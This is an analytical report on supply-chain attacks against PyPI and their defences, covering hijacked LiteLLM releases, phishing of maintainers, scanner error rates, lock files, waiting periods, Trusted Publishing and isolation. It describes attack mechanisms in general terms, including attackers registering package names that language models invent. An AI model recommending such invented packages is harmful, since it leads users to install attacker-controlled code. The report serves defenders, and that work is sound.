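Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, describes how the researcher Lanyado noticed models recommending `huggingface-cli`, a package name they had invented. Lanyado registered a harmless package under that name and recorded 30,000 downloads in three months. Mirrors and scanners also download new packages automatically, so the number of people who followed a model's advice is unknown.

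### Taking over a package people already use

Taking over a popular package is harder than publishing a new one under an invented name, but the attacker then doesn't need to persuade users to install the malicious release. LiteLLM's malicious March releases were downloaded more than 119,000 times in about two and a half hours, while most of the 861 malicious packages above never reached 100 downloads before they were discovered. In the conference talk *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*, Larson (2026) described attacks as moving "From typosquats to packages everybody installs".

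The attack's difficulty depends on whether the attacker needs to compromise a particular package. Suppose a fake login page fools one maintainer in 100. An attacker who needs one particular maintainer's password then has a 1% chance of getting it. An attacker who writes to 1,000 maintainers and will accept any of their packages has a more than 99.99% chance (1 − 0.99^1000) of fooling at least one.

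Larson lists a July 2025 phishing campaign against PyPI's users that used the address pypj.org, one letter away from the real pypi.org. At the end of 2025, PyPI reported that just over 52% of active users had a second login factor that resists phishing.

Stolen credentials can also make the next theft easier, so an attack can spread to more projects than most attackers could break into by hand. The Shai-Hulud attack compromised more than 1,000 npm packages in two waves, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026).

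OWASP's "Easy" rating fits an attacker who will accept any victim, but it is misleading for one who wants a particular company's model. That attacker has to compromise a package the company uses and get the compromised release installed before anyone removes it. The attacker who targeted LiteLLM in October needed a leaked key, several stolen tokens and eleven days.

### How long malicious packages stay available

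Malicious packages used to stay available for months. In the 174 cases from 2015 to 2019, the average time from publication to public report was 209 days. The median was 67 days, but a few packages that lasted for years raised the average. `jeilyfish`, which fetched a script for stealing SSH keys from Windows machines, stayed on PyPI for a year. It was discovered about two weeks after someone published a second package that depended on it.

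*Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (Duan, Alrawi and colleagues, 2020) reported 339 new malicious packages, found by searching the registries around that time. The registries' maintainers confirmed 278 of them. The packages had been available until the researchers searched for them.

By 2023, discovery was faster but still uneven. In the study of 861 PyPI packages, 28% stayed undiscovered for more than two months, and `pyscrapy` lasted five years. Packages could also remain available after PyPI removed them, because many organisations run mirrors (copies of PyPI) and some mirrors don't copy deletions. One at Tsinghua University still held 1,661 of the 2,035 malicious packages the researchers looked for.

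For 72% of the 861 packages, the time from discovery to the last recorded download was longer than the time from release to discovery. This figure overstates the continuing harm, because a single late download by a researcher or an automated system extends the time after discovery.

Fiedler, PyPI's safety engineer, said that malware which once stayed up for months was now gone within hours and often minutes. Fiedler's figures, quoted by the security company Socket, show that PyPI had resolved more than 90% of malware reports within a day since August 2023. In 2025, the slowest reports took four days to resolve. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, Fiedler is still the only full-time employee doing this work and relies on volunteers and outside researchers.

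Quarantine makes quick decisions less risky because an administrator can reverse it (PyPI, 2024). A mistaken quarantine interrupts a legitimate project but does not delete it.

But PyPI's response times don't include the time before the first report. Even the malicious LiteLLM and Telnyx releases of March 2026 went unreported for more than an hour, according to PyPI, and malware in a package with few users may go unreported for much longer.

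Counts of malicious packages aren't enough to tell whether PyPI has become safer, because a malicious LiteLLM release counts the same as a lookalike package that ten people downloaded. Security Boulevard reports that the security company ReversingLabs found 891 malicious packages on PyPI in 2025, down from 1,575 in 2024, while the total across registries rose. The number of reports of malicious packages is no better a measure, because one package can generate many. Larson counted more than 2,800 reports between one PyCon US conference and the next, and LiteLLM alone generated 13 in March.

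Statistics on discovery times, like the list of named cases, leave out attacks that nobody has discovered. *CHASE* describes a package that stole Amazon cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. A study of known attacks conducted at the end of 2021 would not have included it.

### Why scanners raise so many false alarms

Suppose a registry receives 10,000 releases a day, ten of them malicious. A scanner catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That gives nine correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so only about 8% of the alerts are correct. If each alert takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes about nine hours a day, and the scanner still misses one malicious release.

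Real scanners make very different trade-offs. Guo and colleagues tested 11 tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless npm packages. The next table applies five of the results to the same 10,000 releases.

| Scanner | Malicious packages caught | Harmless packages flagged | Correct alerts a day | False alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, without running the code | 98.7% | 85.5% | 9.9 | 8,545 |
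| IntelGuard | 93.8% | 1.5% | 9.4 | 148 |
| GuardDog | 89.9% | 2.5% | 9.0 | 245 |
| SAP, decision-tree version | 65.6% | 0.07% | 6.6 | 7 |
| SocketAI | 44.4% | 0.7% | 4.4 | 71 |

Malicious packages are hard to detect because they call the same functions as harmless ones. A command that starts another program might compile some code or give an attacker control of the machine. Packj flags any package with such abilities, so it catches nearly all malware but raises too many false alarms to be useful for a registry this size. SAP flags only code that closely resembles the 102 examples its developers trained it on. This keeps false alarms low, but SAP caught 87% of malware from 2021 and only 39% of malware from 2023.

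The false-alarm totals are probably higher than they would be for ordinary uploads, because Guo and colleagues used popular packages as their harmless examples, and these tend to set off scanners more often than random packages do.

The catch rates are probably too high, though, because the test contains only malware that someone had already found. The researchers also used GuardDog and another scanner to locate suspicious code for their experts to judge, which may favour those tools. And 81.6% of the malicious packages declared a command to run during installation, while most of the 2026 attacks on machine learning packages ran their code on import or when Python started. The results therefore apply better to throwaway packages than to a compromised LiteLLM.

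Trials on live PyPI uploads have had better results than the 8% in the example. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a scanner set to flag 0.1% of harmless packages. Over 37 days and 91,949 packages, it found an average of 2.48 malicious packages a day and raised about two false alarms a day.

*MalGuard* (2025) reports a similar trial on 64,348 packages uploaded around the start of 2025. The scanner flagged 144, of which 113 were malicious. Most of the 31 false alarms were test uploads, and six were pranks. Neither trial shows how many malicious packages the scanner missed, since nobody checked all the unflagged ones by hand.

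A company can use a more sensitive scanner setting than PyPI because it has fewer releases to check. *One Detector Fits All* also describes a trial at a multinational that monitored the 1,596 packages the company used. The scanner was set to tolerate a 10% false-alarm rate, yet staff had to review only 1.24 false alarms a day.

### What language models changed for each side

Two of the scanners in the table, IntelGuard and SocketAI, use a language model to judge code. Both used GPT-4.1 mini in the test, yet IntelGuard caught more than twice as many malicious packages. SocketAI, which Guo and colleagues rebuilt from its published description, has the model challenge its own detections, and the model often dropped correct ones. SocketAI also checks at most 20 files per package. IntelGuard first finds similar examples in a collection drawn from more than 8,000 reports on earlier attacks and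 gives them to the model.

GPT-4.1 mini is well behind current models, so newer versions of both scanners could do better. But the comparison shows that adding a language model doesn't by itself make a good scanner, since GuardDog, which uses fixed rules, did much better than SocketAI.

Language models also take longer. GuardDog took 2.55 seconds per package, while SocketAI took 146. At those speeds, one machine running GuardDog could check 10,000 releases in about seven hours, but SocketAI would need about 17 machines to check them in a day. A large registry could afford that, though scanning releases before publishing them would add to the delay.

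The best-documented way that language models help attackers is by inventing package names that attackers can register. Spracklen and colleagues also warn that an attacker can surround a malicious package with convincing instructions, documentation and a GitHub repository. A careful developer would check these before installing a package, and language models make all of them easier to produce.

Most attackers haven't needed to hide their code. In the npm collection, 80.3% of the malicious packages used no evasion technique. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the lack of compulsory scanning before publication. Attackers may try harder to avoid detection if npm's planned scans prove effective. They can run the freely available scanners on their own code and keep changing it until the alerts stop.

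Attackers can make malicious packages harder to detect. On average, the tools caught only 52.7% of packages that resisted analysis, for example by not running if a scanner had altered their code. A package that only replaced PyTorch's functions in memory, as in the attack by Gao and colleagues, would also lack the suspicious commands and network traffic that many scanners check for.

Registries and security companies can now fairly easily detect ordinary password-stealing malware in a popular package within hours. Nobody has measured how well they would detect an attacker who tries to stay hidden.

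### What the installing team sees

A team sees only what happens on its own machines, and the theft can be over within seconds. If PyPI removes the package two hours later, that protects people who haven't installed it yet, but not a team whose cloud key has already been copied to someone else's server.

A team's risk of installing a malicious release before it is removed depends on how often the team installs the newest version. LiteLLM's malicious March releases were available for 152 minutes. A job that installed the newest version once a day at a random time had about an 11% chance of getting one (152 of 1,440 minutes), and a weekly job had a 1.5% chance. A build pipeline that did so every hour was certain to get one.

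Automated systems are therefore the most exposed. Nobody watches them run, so slowdowns or odd behavior may also go unnoticed.

Testing a package on a spare machine first doesn't always expose an attack. In the 2015 to 2019 collection, 41% of the malicious packages checked for some condition before doing anything harmful, such as whether the program was running in production or how much money a cryptocurrency wallet contained. A test machine might meet none of these conditions.

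For this team, the attack is hard to detect before it does damage. Afterwards, many victims can find out by comparing their installation records with a public warning, but only if somebody else has discovered the attack.

### What an auditor can find

An auditor looks for weaknesses in the pipeline, so the attacker's stealth doesn't matter. In the email project, the auditor would see within minutes that no versions are pinned and that the training job can read the company's cloud key.

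Checking whether the listed names are the right ones takes more work. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, gave local coding models 300 programming tasks and checked the packages they chose. About half of the names that their tool flagged as invented were already on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. Examples include `pil` and `faiss`. These names would all have passed a check that they exist, so the tool also checks ten features of the name and its PyPI record. A low-quality package isn't necessarily malicious, but an auditor should ask why the project needs it.

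Even a thorough audit of a project's current package list may not reveal a past attack. If the project installed a malicious release last month and has since upgraded to a clean one, the list will contain only the clean version. The auditor needs a record of which files each machine installed and when, and a project that lets pip choose the version may not have kept one.

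## Which defences work, and what does each cost?

A team can avoid most hijacked releases of popular packages with little effort by recording the exact files it installs and waiting a few days before accepting new ones. Neither measure helps much against malicious code that stays hidden for months, so for that the team relies mostly on keeping valuable credentials away from machines that run outside code. Past attacks test the first two measures fairly well, but the case for keeping credentials separate still rests mostly on reasoning.

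### Using fewer packages

A malicious package can't run in a project that never installs it, however the attacker got in. LiteLLM escaped the `mistralai` attack of May 2026 because it didn't install that package. The only other evidence for this defence is a calculation. If each package has the one-in-a-thousand yearly risk of turning malicious assumed earlier, going from 52 packages to 40 lowers the yearly chance that at least one does so from 5.1% to 3.9%.

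The easiest step is to leave out optional dependency groups the project doesn't use. Removing other dependencies means writing and maintaining replacement code, which can have flaws of its own. Readers of Brockmeier's *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (2026) argued about whether removing dependencies is worthwhile. One objected that replacing many small packages with a big one only moves the unread code into one place. Another replied that attackers need a project that is still maintained but whose changes few people review. If that is right, a team gains more by dropping a package with one overworked maintainer than by dropping NumPy.

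### Locking the exact files

With a lock file, the installer hashes each file it downloads and stops if the hash differs from the one the team recorded earlier. Pip's ordinary checksum test uses the hash that PyPI lists at the time of download. A lock file therefore blocks new releases, files that someone has altered on a mirror, and files that a publisher adds to an old release. It doesn't help if the release was already malicious when the team made the lock file.

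PyPI warns that the output of `pip freeze` is not a lock file, because it records versions without hashes. Tools such as `uv lock` and `pip-compile --generate-hashes` do record hashes.

The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM is the best test of pinning so far. PyPI estimates that at least half of installs did not fetch the newest release, presumably because most of those users had pinned or limited the version.

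Pinning Python packages does not stop malicious code that arrives by other routes. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in October the container labels `latest` and `main-stable` both pointed to infected LiteLLM images. A team that installed LiteLLM by one of those labels needed to pin the image's hash as well. Build pipelines have the same problem with the components they download, so PyPI advises identifying these by commit hash instead of by label.

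He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025), in *Pinning Is Futile*, reach a much less favourable conclusion, but they tested a weaker form of pinning. They simulated a year of installs for npm packages and GitHub projects, once with their normal version ranges and once with every direct dependency fixed. Transitive dependencies stayed free to change. The researchers then counted how many packages in the whole list could still update by themselves. For a list of n packages, their model multiplies that number by roughly:

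e^(−0.519 + 0.084 × ln n)

The table gives the result for four sizes.

| Packages in the list | Change in packages free to update |
|---|---|
| 10 | −28% |
| 50 | −17% |
| 305 | −4% |
| 2,000 | +13% |

The benefit disappears at 498 packages, and 26% of the GitHub projects had at least that many. Pinning can backfire because npm may install several versions of a package side by side. If a project pins an old version and another package needs a newer one, npm installs both, each with its own dependencies.

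Pip allows only one version of each package in an environment, so the reversal probably doesn't apply to Python. A complete lock file also pins the transitive dependencies, which the simulated projects left unpinned. The finding is still a good reason to do more than pin the two lines in the email project's `requirements.txt`.

The costs in He and colleagues' simulation are more likely to carry over. Pinned projects had an average of 2.70 packages with known flaws, compared with 2.13 for the others, and 8.78 outdated direct dependencies, compared with 5.96. These figures assume that nobody updated anything by hand all year. A team that refreshed its lock file every month would do better, but would have to do some testing each time.

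A better approach, according to He and colleagues, is for a few maintainers to pin dependencies and review each update on everyone's behalf. In their simulation, the average spread of an attack falls by nearly 30% if the maintainers of 100 well-chosen npm packages do this, and by up to 75% if npm also lets packages pass their complete lists of locked dependencies on to users. The simulation assumes that these reviewers catch every malicious update and cause no delay, so real results would be worse.

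### Waiting before installing

With a waiting period, the installer ignores any release that has been public for less than a set time. For example, the setting `exclude-newer = "P3D"` makes the installer uv wait three days. According to Willison, uv has accepted relative periods like this since December 2025, npm added a minimum age in February 2026, and pip added relative periods in April. PyPI recommends setting the period for the whole machine. Paterson explains in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that if the setting covered only one project, running `pip install litellm` once outside that project would have been enough to infect a developer's machine in March.

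Most hijacked releases are removed well within three days. In six of the eight attacks in the earlier table, the releases stayed on PyPI for about 12 hours or less. `torchtriton` stayed up for five days, so only a longer wait would have protected users, and people who install nightly test builds are unlikely to wait a week for them. Xinference's exposure time is unknown.

Reviews of attacks on other kinds of software also support waiting before installing new releases. Brockmeier reports that Woodruff, who has worked on PyPI's security features, examined ten prominent attacks from 2024 and 2025. Someone usually detected the attack within a week of its start, and Woodruff estimates that a seven-day wait reduces exposure by 80% to 90%. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 incidents from 2018 to 2026 in which a wait could have filtered out most of the attacks.

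Both reviews are biased because they cover attacks that became well known, which may be partly because they were discovered quickly. A week's wait would have been too short for more than half of the malicious packages in the 2015 to 2019 collection. GitHub acknowledges that waiting does little against dormant backdoors and maintainers who sabotage their own packages. It also lists compromised build systems, but whether waiting helps there depends on how fast somebody notices. For example, LiteLLM's build pipeline published the October release, which a three-day wait would have easily avoided.

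A waiting period takes almost no effort to set up, but the setting can be confusing. Brockmeier reports that Nesbitt (2026), in *package managers need to cool down*, found at least ten different names for it. Mistakes are also easy to make and hard to notice. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) describes a repository whose developers had written `default: 4` where the tool expected `default-days: 4`, so the file appeared to require a four-day wait but delayed nothing.

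Tanaka and colleagues studied 1,462 popular repositories that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates. By the end of April 2026, only 135 of them (9.2%) had set a waiting period, usually of seven days. None of the 135 had dropped it entirely, so the delay probably isn't very disruptive, though the study covered only ten months. Of the 75 projects that adopted it purely for security, 43 did so in response to a warning from an automated checker, which suggests that many developers will set a waiting period if prompted by a tool.

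Since July, GitHub's Dependabot has waited three days by default before proposing an ordinary update, according to *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). The delay applies only to Dependabot's proposals, so a build pipeline that runs `pip install` without specifying a version or a waiting period will still fetch a release that is one minute old.

### Updating fast or waiting

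Waiting seven days before installing each new release avoids a malicious one that PyPI withdraws after two hours, but it also delays every security fix by seven days unless fixes are exempt. That delay can be too long. Attackers were using the Struts flaw against Equifax's servers three days after the flaw was announced.

Which danger is larger depends on the machine. For a rough estimate, suppose the 52-package project installs the newest versions once a day. The chance that one of its packages has a malicious release in a year is 5.1%, and a daily job has an 11% chance of installing a release that is available for 152 minutes, so the yearly risk is 0.051 × 0.11, or a little over 0.5%. Waiting removes that risk, but if ten releases a year fix security flaws, it also leaves each of those flaws open for another week. If the extra week raises the chance of a break-in by more than about 0.05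 percentage points per flaw, or one in 1,900, waiting adds more risk than it removes.

A public server could easily exceed that. A training machine that accepts no input from strangers probably won't, so the email project should wait. A build pipeline that installs new versions every hour should usually wait too, because it would otherwise be certain to install the malicious release. Its break-even point is about one in 200 per flaw.

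Exempting security fixes from the waiting period removes most of the conflict between delaying updates and patching quickly. Dependabot still proposes these fixes immediately, and PyPI advises teams to combine a waiting period with a scanner that identifies urgent ones. A developer can lift the wait for one install by setting pip's period to zero days and naming the exact version. That setting applies to the whole command, so pip may also fetch brand-new releases of the package's dependencies. Uv is safer because it lets users exempt a single package.

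Attackers can also abuse exemptions from the waiting period. A reader of Brockmeier's article pointed out that anyone can file an entry in the CVE catalogue, so an attacker might present a malicious release as an urgent fix. Another reader replied that a CVE entry attracts the attention an attacker wants to avoid. That is probably true of most attackers, who want a few hours before anyone notices the release. But a team that drops its waiting period whenever it sees alarming news has a weakness that is easy to exploit.

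Language models may make delaying fixes riskier. As another reader noted, they can quickly identify changes that repair security flaws and generate code to exploits those flaws. Fixes released without an advisory are a particular problem, because attackers may recognise them but the exemption doesn't cover them.

Datadog Security Labs' *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) reports that half of the organisations studied had used at least one dependency within a day of its release.

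### If everyone waits, who finds the attack?

Paterson objects that a waiting period works by "free-riding on the pain and suffering of others". People who haven't configured one install a malicious release and get hacked, which warns everyone else. On this argument, if everyone waited, the attack would go unnoticed until the wait was over.

Woodruff replies that security companies scan new releases immediately, because finding malware is how they make money, and that some users will always want the newest version.

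FutureSearch, one of the victims of the March attack on LiteLLM, was the first to report it to PyPI. A researcher at a security company raised the alarm about the October attack. Scanners therefore still leave some attacks for victims to detect.

Waiting a few days before installing a new release still helps if everyone does it. Suppose that scanners would find seven of ten malicious releases within three days and that only victims would notice the other three. If everyone waits three days, the seven harm nobody, and the other three start doing harm three days later than they do now. All users are better off than if nobody had waited, but careful users lose the early warning they currently get from less careful ones.

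Paterson would prefer the registry itself to delay every release. Debian, a version of Linux, already makes new packages wait two to ten days before they enter its testing edition. An upload queue on PyPI would protect people who have never heard of waiting periods, and PyPI could notify maintainers of each coming release. That notice might have stopped the March attack, because LiteLLM's developers would have learned of releases they had not made.

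Woodruff agrees that a queue would be better but thinks instant publication is hard to take away now that developers expect it. In the Lobsters thread about Paterson's essay, *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, one participant adds that registries would have to decide which security fixes may skip the queue, a job their maintainers are reluctant to take on. Paterson suggests charging companies for faster review. Small maintainers would have to wait, and a developer who needs a change to pass through four packages, each depending on the last, might have to wait four times. PyPI had not announced such a queue by April 2026.

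### Short-lived credentials and attestations

PyPI's Trusted Publishers let projects publish releases without a long-lived token, which attackers have often stolen. A project's maintainers tell PyPI which repository and workflow may publish its releases. When that workflow runs, the build service confirms its identity to PyPI, which issues a short-lived token. An attestation is a signed statement of where and how the release was built, which users can check against the project's usual workflow.

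Trusted Publishing stops an attacker from using a PyPI token months after stealing it, provided that the project also cancels its existing tokens, which Ultralytics had failed to do. Attestations can also expose an upload that bypassed the build pipeline, as in LiteLLM's March attack, because the upload would lack the usual attestation. This is an inference, since LiteLLM was not yet using attestations in March.

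*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from a company with a competing product, states that an attacker can't use a compromised developer account to release malware if only the workflow can publish. LiteLLM's October attack is a clear counterexample, since stolen GitHub tokens were enough to carry it out.

A valid signature proves where code came from but doesn't rule out malicious code. LiteLLM's official pipeline built and signed version 1.107.0 in October 2026, and that version stole passwords even though its signature was genuine.

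The statistical evidence is weak too. Expert Insights' *73% Surge in Malicious Open-Source Packages Signals Supply Chain Trust Crisis* reports that ReversingLabs credits compulsory two-factor login and trusted publishing for the fall in PyPI malware from 2024 to 2025. But PyPI has required two-factor login for publishing since the start of 2024, so the rule applied in both years. Most malicious packages come from accounts that attackers set up themselves, and neither measure blocks those. Better login security may well have prevented some account thefts, but this comparison can't show how many.

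Trusted Publishers are free, but a project may have to change its build service to use them. LiteLLM used CircleCI in March, and Larson still listed support for it as under review in mid-2026. Trusted Publishers also move the risk to GitHub accounts, which then need equally careful protection. PyPI suggests requiring a person to approve each release, but LiteLLM's October attacker also had a stolen token that could approve releases.

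The main difficulty for users is limited coverage. PyPI reports that just over 20% of uploads in 2025 used Trusted Publishers and 17% carried an attestation, so a team that required attestations would have to reject most new files. It makes more sense to require them only for packages that normally have them, where a missing one is a warning sign.

### Inventories and scanners

A component inventory, often called a software bill of materials (SBOM), lists everything in a program. A scanner can check this list for known flaws and known malicious releases. This is the main defence against accidental flaws, and after an attack a company can use the inventory to find within minutes which machines have LiteLLM 1.107.0.

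Equifax's two failed scans show that an incomplete inventory can give false reassurance, because a server that a scan misses appears to be safe. Under a newer standard, packages can include their own component lists, which can cover the compiled libraries that Python inventories tend to miss. Larson names pandas and Pillow among hundreds of projects involved.

Vulnerability scanners are easy to run, but sorting their warnings takes time. A scanner is also third-party code that can itself be compromised, as Trivy was. It needs to read the project's files but doesn't need the PyPI key, so it should run where it can't access that key.

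Scanners that look for suspicious behaviour can catch some harmful packages before anyone has listed them as malicious. A company that watches only the packages it uses can manage the false alarms, as in the trial at a multinational described earlier.

### Curated mirrors

A company can run its own package server that copies only approved releases from PyPI, and block its machines from using PyPI directly. This should stop most lookalike packages and packages whose names were invented by language models, because nobody will have approved them. The server also gives the company one place to enforce a waiting period on new releases, and a log of which machine installed what, which an auditor would otherwise struggle to reconstruct.

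Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that such a server should judge each release on its behaviour instead of delaying them all. Sonatype's product holds back releases that look unusual and lets the rest through. This approach would deliver fixes faster, but the article is partly an advertisement and gives no error rates. A sensible buyer would ask for them, because scanners differ widely.

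A mirror can keep malicious packages that PyPI has deleted, as Tsinghua University's did, so a private server has to copy removals as well as releases. Someone also has to run the server and answer approval requests. If approval takes a week, developers will look for ways around it. A team of two will probably get most of the benefit from a lock file and a waiting period.

### Machines with little to steal

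Isolation limits what a malicious package can reach once it gets in, whichever route it took. In the email project, the company could run training in a container or virtual machine that can read one folder of emails, holds a key that expires when the job ends, and can contact only the addresses it needs. A password stealer would find only that nearly worthless key and have nowhere obvious to send it. A malicious package could still read the emails and damage the model, because the training job needs access to both.

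Deleting stored keys isn't enough on a cloud machine. Cornelißen describes how the October malware also requested the machine's own credentials from the cloud provider's local information service. The company therefore also has to restrict what the machine is allowed to do.

LiteLLM's history is the closest thing to a test of isolation. After the March attack, Dholakia and Jaff planned four separate environments for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing. That separation would very likely have kept Trivy away from the publishing credentials. It didn't stop the October attack, which began in the experimental Agent Platform. Isolation works only if it covers every system that holds a powerful key, including experiments that people don't think of as part of the product.

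insanitybit (2025), in *on dependency cooldowns*, argues that this matters more than waiting, since most of the attacks used stolen keys and overly broad permissions. The essay would like package installers to run code in a sandbox by default and to record every release in a public log. The reasoning is good, but the developer of the email project can't install an option that doesn't exist yet, while a waiting period takes one line.

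Setting pip to install only wheels, not source packages, stops packages from running code during installation. This would have blocked most of the throwaway malware in the older studies but few of the large attacks of 2026.

Isolation probably takes the most work of these defences. Somebody has to work out which files, network addresses and permissions each job needs, and update the list when the job changes. Researchers who try a new package every day will find the limits annoying. A reasonable compromise is to start by isolating the machines that hold customer data or can publish releases.

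### Quarantine by the registry

Quarantine works against every delivery route once someone has reported the package, and users don't have to configure anything. PyPI built it as a reversible alternative to deletion, which is almost impossible to undo.

It is also the best-tested defence. During the March attack on LiteLLM, users downloaded the malicious releases about 780 times a minute on average, and PyPI quarantined them 72 minutes after the first report. Halving that interval would have prevented roughly 28,000 downloads, but even an immediate quarantine would not have helped the people who installed LiteLLM in the 79 minutes before the report.

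The registry's staff do most of this work. PyPI's only full-time employee for it faced more than 900 new projects a day in 2026. Automatic quarantine saves that person time, but quarantining `telnyx` still took almost two hours.

PyPI's 14-day limit on adding files to a release should make clean-up simpler, because an attacker can no longer add malicious files to an old, trusted release whose other files are safe. PyPI adopted the limit after participants at a developers' summit agreed that maintainers who needed to support a new version of Python could publish a new release instead of adding files to an old one.

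### Advice and law

OWASP recommends virtual environments as a defence against this weakness, but they don't limit which files a package can open. A virtual environment is a separate folder with its own package versions, which prevents version conflicts. A package inside one still runs as the user who started it and can open that user's emails and keys.

Draft v0.3 also wrongly lists PEP 476 as a package verification tool. PEP 476 is a 2014 proposal that made Python's built-in web functions check the certificate of the server they contact. This check helps confirm that a program has reached the real PyPI, but it doesn't detect a malicious package hosted there. PEP 480, a proposal for signing packages, is closer to what OWASP describes.

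PyPI's guidance of April 2026 is more useful because it responds to particular attacks. PyPI advises developers to wait for a set period before installing new releases and to use lock files with hashes. It advises maintainers to secure their release workflows, switch to Trusted Publishers, and use two-factor login for their email and code-hosting accounts as well as PyPI. The guidance covers little about limiting what installed packages can access on a user's machine.

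That gap is smaller in the guidance on AI supply chains from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), issued with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It advises organisations to give software only the permissions it needs, scan it for malware, check hashes and signatures, and keep inventories that cover models and training data as well as packages. It also warns that a hash or signature can't reveal changes made to data before publication. The guidance recommends prompt security patches but doesn't discuss waiting periods. It isn't binding and lets organisations choose their own priorities.

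Some binding duties exist, but they mostly concern the consequences of an attack. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires appropriate security for personal data. A company that learns of a breach has 72 hours to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If a malicious package copied EU customers' emails, this rule would apply to the email project.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act deals with software more directly. As adopted in 2024, it has required companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents in their products since September 11, 2026. From December 11, 2027, they must also check third-party components and keep an inventory. The email project would fall outside the act because the company uses the software itself and doesn't sell it.

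### Defences against each delivery route

In the table, "tested" means that a study measured the defence's effect or that the defence was used against a real attack, whether or not it worked. "Reasoned" means that the effect follows from how the defence works but nobody has measured it.

| Defence | Lookalike or invented name | Hijacked release of a known package | Malicious code hidden for months | Accidental flaw |
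|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer packages | Helps (reasoned) | Helps (tested in one case, `mistralai`) | Helps (reasoned) | Helps (reasoned) |
| Lock file with hashes | No help if the wrong name is in the file (reasoned) | Helps (tested, LiteLLM in March) | Helps only if the locked version is older than the attack (reasoned) | Harms if nobody updates (tested for simple pinning in npm) |
| Waiting period | Helps if someone reports the package in time (reasoned) | Helps in most cases (tested against past attacks) | Little help (tested against past attacks) | Harms unless fixes are exempt (reasoned) |
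| Short-lived credentials and attestations | No help (reasoned) | Stops reuse of old tokens (reasoned); failed against a hijacked pipeline (tested, LiteLLM in October) | No help if a maintainer accepts the code (reasoned) | No help (reasoned) |
| Inventory and scanner | Behaviour scanners catch many (tested) | Helps with clean-up (reasoned) | Helps after discovery (reasoned) | Helps, but can miss machines (tested, Equifax) |
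| Curated mirror | Helps (reasoned) | Helps if it delays or screens releases (reasoned) | Little help (reasoned) | Harms if approval is slow (reasoned) |
| Isolated machine with few credentials | Limits damage (reasoned) | Limits damage (reasoned) | Limits damage (reasoned) | Limits damage (reasoned) |
| Quarantine by the registry | Shortens exposure (tested) | Shortens exposure (tested) | Helps only after discovery (reasoned) | No help (reasoned) |
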